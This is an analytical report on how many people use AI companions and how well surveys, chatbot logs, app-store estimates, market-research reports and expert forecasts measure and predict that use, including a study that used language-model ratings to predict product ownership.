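In spring 2022, the researchers recruited 678 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent saw a list of either 25 products that contained AI or 40 that did not. They marked which products they had heard of and which their household owned, then rated a few of the familiar ones. Ownership ranged from 69% for smart televisions to zero for window-cleaning robots.

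The main model used four attributes: usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence. Each was the average of three ratings on a seven-point scale. Respondents judged what people in general thought of a product, so those who didn't own it could answer too. The researchers later asked two language models without web access, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for the same ratings.

The researchers predicted ownership of each product using a regression fitted to the other 64. They did this for both 2022 and 2025, when they repeated the ownership questions with 683 people. The regression also included the number of years since each product's launch.

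| Information used for the prediction | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
| Years since launch and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Years since launch and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years since launch and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Compared with using only the launch date, people's ratings cut the error by 17% and Claude's cut it by 51%. In a check that randomly gave each product another product's ratings, the average error rose to 14.8 points, so the ratings contain real information. Ease of use had the most weight in the regression for all three sets of ratings.

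An average error of seven points is still large for most new products, since the median product on the list, a smart lock, had an ownership rate of only 8.4% in 2022. On the 26 best-known products, the error was 9.9 points with Claude's ratings and 13.3 with people's.

The language models may have done well because their training data showed which products had become popular. The survey results were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised them, but it could have rated air fryers highly because its training data showed that they had sold well. The researchers compared older and newer versions of each model on 16 recent products and found no pattern of ratings moving in the expected direction once the training data could have included how a product had fared. They describe this test as only suggestive, because the training data for every version already covered how the 65 older products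 had fared.

The ratings of social influence are more suspect. The two language models agreed with each other on this attribute but hardly at all with people. Vartanova and colleagues think the models treated it as a question about how widely people use a product. If so, the regression was partly predicting ownership from an estimate of ownership.

The attributes did not help predict changes in ownership. Assuming that ownership would stay the same from 2022 to 2025 gave an average error of 3.2 points. A regression on 2022 ownership and the product's age reduced this to 2.56, and adding the attribute ratings left it between 2.55 and 2.61. Ownership of most products barely changed in three years, so a longer study might find an effect.

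Vartanova and colleagues warn that they have not shown the method can forecast a product before anyone owns it. Every product in the test was already on the market, and the raters had encountered it. The ownership rates describe their Prolific sample, not the American population.

The predictions are at least published, so they can be checked. For 2027, the regression with Claude's ratings predicts that 1.0% of respondents will own the 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot, while the one with GPT-5.5's ratings predicts 0.4%. For an ultrasonic kitchen knife, the figures are 5.6% and 7.9%. The two versions were about equally accurate on older products, but some of their predictions for new ones differ severalfold.

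The method would be harder to apply to AI companions because it predicts ownership, while the open question about companions is how often people will use them. Nearly everyone with a phone can already open a chatbot, and typing to one is easy, so a method that gives most weight to ease of use might predict very wide adoption. The attributes that matter for use may also differ from those that matter for ownership. Vartanova and colleagues cite a study of 26 online recommender systems in which perceived usefulness was the only one of three attributes related to use, and it explained 30% of the variation between systems.

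### What people say they will buy

Forecasters can also ask people whether they intend to buy a product. According to Vartanova and colleagues' summary of earlier research, such surveys overestimate adoption because people often don't do what they say they will.

Intentions are still useful in some cases. In 2000, Scott Armstrong, Vicki Morwitz and V. Kumar compared forecasts for existing products and services, including cars and mobile phone service. Forecasts that used purchase intentions were more accurate than extrapolations of past sales, and combining several such forecasts reduced the error by about a third. In 2007, Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta examined data from many earlier studies and found that intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than long ones, and when questions were about a specific brand or model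 rather than a whole category. A survey asking whether people expect to have an AI companion in 2030 would cover a new product, a long period and a whole category, the three conditions in which intentions were less closely related to purchases.

Market researchers usually correct for overstatement by discounting the answers. Suppose 10% of people say they will definitely buy a product and 20% say they probably will. If researchers assume that three-quarters of the first group and a quarter of the second will buy, they forecast 12.5%, much less than the 30% who expressed interest. These rates have to come from earlier products. For a familiar type of product, a company may have years of surveys and sales to compare. For a new type, it has to borrow rates from a different type, and the forecast depends on which one it chooses.

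The usual discount could even be in the wrong direction for AI companions, because some people might be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they would like an artificial friend, and others may not expect to want one until they are lonely. The 2007 analysis also found that intentions are better at predicting whether people will try a product than at predicting its total sales. Trying a chatbot is often free, so a survey might give a fair idea of how many people will try one. But respondents who have never had an AI companion are poorly placed to predict whether they will still be talking to it every day a year later.

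## How many people use AI companions

A forecast of AI companion use needs a starting figure, and the published figures for American adults in 2026 range from 4% to 35%. The surveys asked about different things, so these figures conflict less than they seem to. AI companies and app stores also record what people do, but their records count messages, devices or dollars, and converting these to numbers of people requires further assumptions.

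### Surveys of adults

The best American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of the adults (49%) used AI chatbots. Of these users, 20% said they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 8% said they ever used them "for companionship". *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives these figures as 10% and 4% of all adults. Pew asked about the two purposes separately, so the 4% is not a stricter count of the people who get emotional support.

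Both questions are open to interpretation, and neither covers how often people use chatbots this way. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to reply to an angry sister could reasonably say yes to "emotional support or advice", while someone who chats to it every evening might say no to "companionship" because the word sounds sad.

*The Rise of AI Companions*, an Elon University study (Rainie and Husser, 2026), gives a much higher figure, classifying 27% of American adults who use the internet as "companion users". In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people and kept the 1,000 who used AI often enough and for emotional or social purposes. Of these 1,000, 66% had used AI for entertainment in the previous six months, 38% for personal advice, 20% because of loneliness and 9% for romantic chat.

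Using a chatbot for entertainment was evidently enough to count as a companion user. Among the small group of companion users who open a chatbot only a few times a year, the shares who mentioned personal advice, feelings, loneliness, sharing experiences, role-play and romance add up to only 56%. At least 44% therefore mentioned none of these and must have qualified some other way, and entertainment is the only other purpose on the list that sounds at all social.

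When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of companion users in the survey chose "just a tool", like a search engine or calculator, and 36% would not miss talking to it about personal matters at all. Many of them would disagree with the survey's co-sponsor, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which writes that companion users have built "bonds of connection, confidence and trust" with AI.

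The survey is more informative when its narrower answers are multiplied by 27%:

| Answer | Share of companion users | Share of all online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to discuss feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Consider their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Used AI because of loneliness | 20% | 5% |
| AI has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% | 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |
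| Used Character.AI | 8% | 2% |

Most of these results are close to Pew's 4% and 10%. The two surveys differ much more in how they define a companion than in the behavior they report.

That explanation doesn't work as well for the survey firm Verasight's results. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May said they had used an AI companion app, which is equivalent to about 95 million American adults. The 35% is made up of 10% who had used one once, 17% who had used one several times and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Verasight asked "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" without giving examples or a definition. Yet Pew found that only 3% of adults ever use Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. Unless a great many people have tried a companion app and stopped using it, Verasight's respondents must have been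 counting other things, most likely ChatGPT and perhaps voice assistants such as Siri.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes the most useful survey question about frequency. Its 2,028 participants were adults in Britain who matched the census and had signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month. Before the trial began, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These shares may be too high for Britain as a whole, because people who volunteer for a month of conversations with AI are presumably keener on it than other people.

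Kirk and colleagues also report that 5% used AI designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI. The 68% can't be the share of all participants who used general-purpose AI for company or support, because only 33% sought either from any AI. If both percentages refer to that 33%, fewer than 2% of all participants used a companion app. If the 5% refers to everyone, 5% did. Either way, general-purpose chatbots are far more common for this purpose than companion apps.

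| Survey | People asked | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online, May 2026 | Emotional or social use, including entertainment | 27% |
| Verasight | US adults, May 2026 | Have ever used a companion app | 35% |
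| Verasight | US adults, May 2026 | "Frequent user" of companion apps | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK trial participants | Company, social interaction or support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK trial participants | The same, weekly | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK trial participants | The same, daily | 4% |

### Teenagers and young adults

Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use "as high as 70%" among American teenagers. A Pew survey of the same age group found that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and 54% for homework (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). A figure near 70% is believable only if it counts anyone who has ever used a companion and defines "companion" very broadly, much like Autonomy's finding that four in five young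 British adults had interacted with one.

Young adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts their share at twice that of all adults. It is also well above the 12% for teenagers, so AI companionship may not be mainly a teenage habit. However, the figures come from separate surveys, and teenagers may be less willing to admit to using chatbots this way.

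The age pattern changes under Elon's broader definition. People aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to be companion users (38%) as those aged 18 to 29 (36%), and the share fell to 14% among people over 65. These differences probably reflect who uses chatbots, and who uses them for fun, more than who is lonely.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Pew's two figures come from the same people in the same week, so changing "emotional support or advice" to "companionship" alone cuts the share by more than half. In the Elon survey, the share falls from 27% for any social or emotional use to about 2% for romantic chat.

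The frequency of use a survey asks about affects the estimate about as much as the definition does. Kirk and colleagues kept the definition the same and found eight times as many users in the past year as daily users. Verasight didn't define "frequent user", so one respondent might have meant every night and another twice a month. The Elon survey found that 36% of companion users use a chatbot daily, but this counts any chatbot used for any purpose. It would include someone who writes code with Claude every day but asked it about a break-up only once.

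The choice of population has a smaller effect. Elon's survey left out people who don't use the internet, but if 95% of adults are online and nobody else uses AI, its 27% becomes 26% of all adults. How a firm finds respondents could matter more. Pew recruits its panel at random, but people drop out at every stage and only about 3% of those first approached end up answering. YouGov uses online panels, and Verasight combines random recruitment by post and text message with online advertising. Online panels may attract people who like technology. In the Elon survey, 66% of daily chatbot users counted as companion users, compared with 30% of those who used chatbots a few times a year, so a sample with even slightly too many frequent users would raise the total.

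Misreporting can also inflate a small percentage. Suppose 3% of people really do something, and 5% of respondents click yes or no at random to finish the survey quickly. The measured share is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 5.4%

which is nearly double the truth. The same carelessness would hardly change Pew's 49% for chatbot use, because random answers also average 50%.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain Verasight's 35%, however. Three of the four answers were versions of yes, so random clicking would produce a yes 75% of the time. If only 10% of adults had tried a companion app, 38% of the sample would have had to answer at random for the total to reach 35%. Confusion about the term is a better explanation. Embarrassment, by contrast, lowers reported use, especially romantic use, and none of these surveys included a check of people's answers against usage records.

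### Conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots can see what people type, so they don't have to rely on what users remember or admit. The largest study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published with a Harvard economist in 2025. The researchers sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By comparison, programming made up 4.2%. OpenAI's researchers called the personal category "fairly small" and contrasted it with earlier claims that therapy was a core use of chatbots, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

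Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It classified 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the person had an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

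Several of Anthropic's choices lowered these figures. The researchers removed conversations in which people wrote stories or fictional dialogue, and they kept role-play only if the person had sent at least four messages. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, and people who want it can easily use another product. Some long conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship, which makes sorting conversations by topic less certain. Although the low share is good evidence of how people use Claude, it is weak evidence of how they use Character.AI.

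Both companies have published newer data. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026, then kept only unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total. The 6% is not comparable to the earlier 2.9% for emotional use because it measures a different category. It covers questions about what to do in one's personal life, more than half of them about health or careers, and excludes people who only wanted company.

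OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It separates messages that ask for information, messages that request a task, and messages that express views or feelings without seeking anything in return. The last group is an imperfect measure of companionship, because a lonely person who asks how to make friends would be counted in the first. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that, in an earlier release of the data, the share of work-related messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Personal use therefore grew relative to work, but it includes recipes and holiday plans as well as any companionship.

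### Few messages, many people

Pew's finding that 20% of chatbot users get emotional support or advice can easily be true even if only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection, because people who use a chatbot for support also use it for much else. At the time of the OpenAI study, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users who sent 2.5 billion messages a day. The average user therefore sent 25 messages a week, of which about half a message was on these topics. The table shows how many such messages each person would have to send per week if only some users sent them.

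| Share of users who send personal messages | Personal messages per sender per week |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 20% (Pew's share for emotional support or advice) | 2.4 |
| 8% (Pew's share for companionship) | 5.9 |
| 1% | 48 |

All four rows produce the same log. The second and third rows are only illustrations, because Pew surveyed Americans and OpenAI counted messages worldwide. But a couple of messages a week is believable for someone who occasionally asks for advice. A survey also counts everyone who ever does this, including those who didn't do it during the weeks the researchers sampled.

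The logs do rule out some possibilities. Suppose 8% of ChatGPT's users talked to it for company every day and sent ten messages each time. They would send 70 messages a week, and companionship would account for

0.08 × 70 ÷ 25 ≈ 22%

of all messages. The actual share was about 2%, even with role-play included. At ten messages a day, fewer than 1% of users could have been using ChatGPT this way. The limit would be higher if OpenAI's classifier missed a lot of companionship, which is possible, because someone who talks about football every night for the sake of company will look like a football fan.

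Anthropic's figures count conversations rather than messages, so a three-hour conversation about loneliness has the same weight as a single question about spelling. The figures may therefore understate the time people spend on companionship. Anthropic also did not analyse individual users in the 2025 study, so the 2.9% could have come from many people or from a few who returned constantly.

The limited evidence suggests that few adults use chatbots for company every day. About half of American chatbot users use one daily. If that also holds for the 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship, about 2% of adults use chatbots daily and sometimes use them for company, but not all of them will use them for company every day. In the British trial, 4% of participants reported daily use for company or emotional support. A reasonable estimate is that 1% to 4% of adults in either country use chatbots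 daily for these purposes, and the lower half of that range fits the logs better.

### App-store estimates

Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales, covers the companion apps that the chatbot logs miss. It counts apps in which people talk to AI characters with personalities, such as Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai, and leaves out general-purpose chatbots. By July 2025, people had downloaded these apps 220 million times from Apple's and Google's stores and spent $221 million in them, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), or about one dollar per download.

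Downloads of AI companion apps rose 88% from a year earlier in the first half of 2025, to 60 million. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) cites Appfigures' revenue estimate of $82 million for those six months and forecasts more than $120 million for the full year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since a second half equal to the first would bring the total to $164 million.

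Of the 337 companion apps that earned money, 128 were released that year, but the top 10% earned 89% of the revenue. Launching an app is now so cheap that the number of new apps is better evidence of developers' hopes than of demand. Downloads have the same weakness as Second Life's registrations, and they also leave out people who use Character.AI only through its website.

The download estimates provide another check on Verasight's 35%. If 95 million American adults had each downloaded just one companion app, they would account for 43% of all downloads worldwide up to July 2025. Some people use only websites, and downloads have continued since then, but the 35% is still hard to take literally.

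### Company figures

Character.AI's 20 million monthly users spend an average of 80 minutes a day talking to its characters, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in The Decoder's *Character AI keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That is close to the time people spend on YouTube. The average presumably includes only the days people use the app, since a daily average of 80 minutes across everyone who opens it at least once a month would be extraordinary.

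Heavy use has brought in little money. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates Character.AI's recurring revenue at $30 million, or about $1.50 per monthly user per year. Sacra's *Character.AI* puts Replika's revenue at $24 million to $30 million from about 2 million monthly users, or $12 to $15 each. A forecaster who judged the two apps by revenue would think they were about the same size, but Character.AI has about ten times as many users.

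The most detailed figures come from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that had to disclose them before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax runs a companion app called Talkie, known as Xingye in China, where people talk to virtual characters. Its draft listing document reports several counts for the two versions combined.

| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
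|---|---|---|---|
| Users ever, at end of period | 10.4 million | 96.1 million | 147.1 million |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Paying users during period | 0.12 million | 0.59 million | 1.39 million |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |

About one in seven of the users MiniMax had ever signed up by September 2025 was active in a typical month, and fewer than one in a hundred had paid anything that year. These are counts of devices rather than people, so someone who replaced a phone and reinstalled the app would count twice in the total ever signed up. A user counts as active in a month after doing just one thing in the app.

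Talkie earned 60% of its 2025 revenue from advertising, which Appfigures' estimates of consumer spending leave out. The estimates also leave out Android phones in mainland China, where Google's store does not operate. The omission could be large, because Talkie and Xingye alone had reached two-thirds as many devices as Appfigures' total for all companion apps worldwide.

Audited accounts give more reliable revenue figures, but the figures are less specific to companions. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which Ernst & Young audited, gives revenue of $53.1 million for the company's consumer products. These include Hailuo AI, which is a video generator, not a companion app.

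### Growth and decline

General chatbot use has clearly grown. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used them in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. The true increase was probably larger, because Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one, which leaves out people who tried one and stopped. More people could therefore use a chatbot as a companion, but Pew's published trend doesn't cover companionship, so it doesn't show whether the share who do so has changed.

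For companion apps, the picture is less clear than the yearly growth rates suggest. Talkie's monthly users averaged 20.1 million in the first nine months of 2025, up 62% from the same months of 2024. But MiniMax also reported an average of 14.69 million for the whole of 2024 and 12.40 million for its first nine months, which together imply an average for the last three months of

(12 × 14.69 million − 9 × 12.40 million) ÷ 3 ≈ 21.6 million

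Talkie had about 7% fewer monthly users in 2025 than at the end of 2024. New users fell more sharply, from 30 million in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of 17 million a quarter in 2025. Revenue rose from $5.9 million to an average of $6.3 million a quarter.

The decline doesn't prove that people were losing interest. MiniMax cut its selling and distribution expenses by 40% in 2025, to $51.9 million, and attributes the cut to lower spending on promotion. Less advertising would bring in fewer new users even if the app were just as popular. But the decline does suggest that advertising produced some of the earlier growth, and that many of the users it brought in didn't stay.

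More recent results don't show whether Talkie grew. In MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), revenue from consumer products doubled from a year earlier, to $42.6 million. But Talkie's share of consumer revenue had already dropped from 89% in 2024 to 49% in the first nine months of 2025 as MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, grew, so Hailuo AI could account for all of the increase.

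After lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). The number of under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier restrictions (Dataconomy, *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users*, 2025). The Decoder's figure of 20 million monthly users dates from before the ban, when most users were Generation Z or younger, so the present number could be lower. *Character.AI Review 2026*, from the review site Clank (2026), mentions a peak of 28 million in mid-2024, but that number comes secondhand from another statistics site and isn't enough to establish a decline.

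The British trial offers some evidence on whether people who start using AI for company will keep doing so. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI adjusted to be warm and eager for a relationship, and gave others one that was cold and formal. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the warm version 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet participants grew sadder about ending their conversations as the weeks passed, and those with the warm version became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. If real users respond the same way, some will stop using AI companions as the novelty fades and others will continue because they feel attached, but the month-long trial was too short to show which group is larger.

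### What each measure can show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question on ever-use | How many people have tried something they regard as an AI companion | Whether they still use it, or whether others would call it a companion |
| Survey question on purpose and frequency | The share of a population who say they use AI for company weekly or daily | Use that people forget, hide or exaggerate |
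| Share of messages or conversations | How much of one chatbot's traffic is personal | How many people are involved, or what happens on other services |
| App downloads | Interest in trying companion apps | Regular use, or any use through websites and general-purpose chatbots |
| Spending in app stores | How much people pay for companion apps on their phones | Free use, advertising revenue and payments made on websites |
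| Monthly active users | Whether one app's audience is growing | Daily use, or the number of separate people |
| Audited company revenue | How much money a company earned | The number of users, or the part that companionship played when a company combines its products |

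## Published forecasts for AI companions

People already spend money on AI companions and tell pollsters that they use them, so readers can check a forecast's starting figure now. The starting figures in the revenue forecasts differ by a factor of more than 60. The most careful forecast of use starts from a single poll, which let respondents decide what companionship means.

### Market-size reports

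360iResearch's *AI Companion Platform Market by Component, Deployment Type, Pricing Model, Application, End-User* gives the lowest starting figure, valuing the market at $598 million in 2025. For the same year, Global Market Insights' *AI Companion App Market Size & Share 2026* (2025) gives $17.2 billion, and Fortune Business Insights' *AI Companion Market Size, Share, and Industry Analysis* gives $37.7 billion. Grand View Research gives $28.2 billion for 2024, which becomes $36.9 billion in 2025 at its forecast growth rate.

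The last column of the table shows each firm's 2025 figure divided by $164 million, double Appfigures' estimate of spending in companion apps in the first half of that year. That total is generous, since Gadget Review's forecast for the full year is lower.

| Publisher | Market in 2025 | Yearly growth | Implied market in 2030 | 2025 figure ÷ app spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360iResearch | $0.6 billion | 7.4% | $0.9 billion | 3.6 |
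| Global Market Insights | $17.2 billion | 23.5% | $49 billion | 105 |
| Grand View Research | $36.9 billion | 30.8% | $141 billion | 225 |
| Fortune Business Insights | $37.7 billion | 31.2% | $147 billion | 230 |

These app-store figures don't include all the money companion apps earn. But even if the apps' true revenue were five times as high, the three larger estimates would still be 21 to 46 times that amount.

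The growth rate for Global Market Insights is calculated from the firm's own totals of $17.2 billion in 2025 and $115.3 billion in 2034. The firm itself gives a rate of 27.4% a year, but nine years of growth at that rate would produce $152 billion, about a third more than the firm forecasts. If the 27.4% applies only to the eight years after 2026, the market would first have to shrink to $16.6 billion in 2026. The firm's passage on Japan describes China instead.

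### What the estimates include

Grand View Research's first example of an AI companion is Zoom's AI Companion, a workplace software feature that summarises conversations and picks out tasks. Eligible paying customers get it at no extra cost, so an analyst who includes it has to decide how much of a company's Zoom subscription is spending on companionship. Grand View Research also counts Replika, software that adjusts smart-home devices, and IBM's Watson Assistant, which answers customer-service enquiries.

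Fortune Business Insights likewise includes customer-service agents and "productivity bots", and it lists Amazon, Google, IBM and OpenAI as leading companies alongside the makers of Replika and Character.AI. Lucintel forecasts growth of 13.8% a year to 2030 in its *AI Virtual Companion Market Report* and names hospitals as the largest area of use.

Broad definitions explain some of the gap, as they did for the metaverse, but they may not explain all of it. At the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of about $6.4 billion a year from everything they sold, including programming tools. That is less than a quarter of Grand View Research's estimate for that year. The rest would have to come from other companies' assistants and business software. Fortune Business Insights' figure for 2025 is also above the $30.4 billion yearly rate the three companies had reached by December.

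Differences in definition also don't explain how the estimates rank by size. 360iResearch has the smallest estimate, even though it counts AI chips, consulting, customer support and medical diagnostics. The 15 companies it profiles include Oracle, Samsung and the chipmaker NXP, but not the makers of Replika or Character.AI. Its total is the closest to recorded app spending, but presumably by coincidence, since it mostly measures something else.

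The Global Market Insights forecast has the narrowest title, "AI companion app", so its figures are the easiest to test. It attributes about $11.1 billion, or 64.3% of the 2025 market, to smartphones and tablets, which is 67 times the app spending estimated from Appfigures' data. It also puts American revenue at $5.8 billion. In a Pew survey, 4% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship. If all the revenue came from them, each would have paid about $540 in a year. By comparison, Replika, which charges for much of what it offers, earns $12 to $15 a year per monthly user.

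The forecast growth rates are modest compared with recent growth. Companion apps earned 64% more in the first part of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to BusinessGhana, while none of these firms expects growth above about 31%. The problem is the forecasts' starting point. Even if app spending kept growing at 64% every year, it would reach about $1.9 billion in 2030 and would not match Global Market Insights' figure for 2025 until about 2034.

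Even 1% of one of the larger market estimates is far too high a goal for a small company deciding whether to build a companion app. One per cent of Fortune Business Insights' estimate for 2025 is $377 million, more than twice what people spent that year in all the companion apps Appfigures tracks.

### ARK Invest's path to $70 billion

The American investment firm ARK Invest started from a much smaller figure and forecast much faster growth. *Is AI Companionship The Next Frontier In Digital Entertainment?* (June 2024) defines the market as entertainment and socialising with virtual characters that run on generative AI. It forecasts that annual revenue will rise from $30 million to $70 billion by 2030 in a base case, and to $150 billion in an optimistic one.

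The article describes this as growing "five-fold". The increase is really 2,333-fold in the base case and 5,000-fold in the optimistic case, so the word "thousand" may have dropped out. The six years from 2024 to 2030 would require yearly growth of

($70 billion ÷ $30 million)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 264%

in the base case and 314% in the optimistic one. ARK gives lower rates, 200% and 240%, which are about right for seven years of growth. Its analysts presumably treated the $30 million as revenue for 2023.

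Unlike the market-research firms, ARK published the steps of its calculation:

| | Starting point | 2030, base case | 2030, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 15 million | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Hours of use per year, all users | 1.2 billion | 700 billion | 900 billion |
| Revenue per hour | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Annual revenue | $30 million | $70 billion | $150 billion |

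Most of the forecast revenue growth comes from the number of users, which rises 200-fold, while hours per user and revenue per hour each roughly triple. ARK arrived at three billion users by comparing companions with social media and online games. It fitted a logistic curve to the history of each, averaged their saturation levels, and assumed that companions would reach that average, a little over 40% of internet users. It expected this to happen by 2030 because companions had so far spread about 150% faster than the other two had in their first six years.

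That comparison is weaker than it sounds because ARK compared the early growth of companions mainly with its own estimates. ARK dates social media from 1997, but its data on social media users begin in 2008. For online games, it has one observation from 1996 and then none until 2017. Fitted curves supply nearly all the early figures. ARK also measures the growth of companions from 2018, as the year Replika launched, although the same article gives Replika's launch as 2017. The later start makes the growth look faster.

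The choice of cases is a larger problem. Social media and online games are two of the most successful forms of entertainment ever sold, and early data on companions can't show that they will become as popular. Including Second Life and virtual-reality headsets, which were also new ways to spend time with simulated people or places, would have lowered the average a great deal. Replika's monthly users had peaked at 2.5 million in June 2021, three years before ARK published its forecast.

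ARK's estimate of $0.10 in revenue per hour depends on a similar comparison. It adds together average rates for social media advertising, influencer marketing, games and dating subscriptions, so a companion would have to earn money in all these ways at once. The article's historical precedent, video games, also grew much more slowly than the article's forecast. Video game revenue grew about fivefold after inflation between 1975 and 2000, or 7% a year, even as games went from text on a screen to elaborate graphics.

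ARK's best evidence is about demand. Americans spent 7.4 waking hours a day alone in 2022, up from 5.3 in 2003, which leaves more time that a companion could fill. The firm also estimates that the cost of AI entertainment was falling by 75% a year. But people who are alone aren't necessarily lonely, and companions have to compete for their time with television, games and other phone apps.

### ARK's forecast against revenue so far

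ARK's $30 million starting figure was probably too low. If companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025, about 64% more than a year earlier, they earned about $50 million in the first half of 2024. That is an annual rate of about $100 million, more than three times ARK's figure for roughly the same date. The low base made the required growth look even more extreme than it was.

Even with the corrected starting figure, the forecast requires much faster growth than has been recorded. Revenue would have to grow by 236% a year to go from $164 million in 2025 to the base case of $70 billion in 2030, and by 291% a year to reach $150 billion. At the recorded growth rate of 64%, it would reach about $1.9 billion, one thirty-sixth of the base case. If total revenue in 2025 was five times app spending, because Appfigures misses advertising and other sources, it would still have to grow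 by 143% a year to reach $70 billion.

For ARK's base case to come true, total hours would have to grow by about 150% a year. But EMARKETER reports that time in AI companion apps grew 40% in the United States in 2025, while time in AI assistant apps, such as ChatGPT, grew 411%. EMARKETER also estimates that people worldwide spent 3.4 trillion hours on social media and messaging that year. ARK's 700 billion hours would be about a fifth of that.

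The most likely defence of ARK's user forecast is that AI assistants are growing rapidly. ChatGPT and Gemini already have more than a billion users each, so billions of people may well have access to an AI that can keep them company by 2030. But ARK's revenue forecast was for virtual characters, and someone who occasionally confides in a general-purpose chatbot adds little to that revenue. It is reasonable to expect that forecast to be at least ten times too high.

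### A panel forecast of daily use

The best forecast of how many people will use AI companions comes from the expert panel whose forecasts of AI capabilities soon proved too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports forecasts from autumn 2025 of the share of American adults who would say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Each gave a median forecast, along with 25th and 75th percentile forecasts.

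| End of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Typical expert's own 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% | 7–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% | 15–45% |

A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', but the general public expected only 20% by 2040.

The panel's forecast is more cautious than ARK's. Its median rises in almost a straight line from the 6% that the organisers gave as the current level, gaining 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year. Relative growth therefore slows from about 23% a year up to 2027 to 7% a year in the 2030s. Even so, zero growth would fall below the typical expert's range for 2027.

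The 6% figure for daily use comes from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which also found that 16% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, had used AI for companionship. AP-NORC did not define companionship. The 6% is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, seven months later, that only 4% of adults ever use chatbots for this purpose. One possible reason is that AP-NORC asked about AI in general, so people who talk to a smart speaker could have said yes.

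If the starting level was really 2% or 3%, use would have to more than triple in two and a half years to reach 10% by the end of 2027. The forecasters had little way of knowing this, because they saw the 6% beside the question. This error would be like the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey, except that it would make the forecasts too high.

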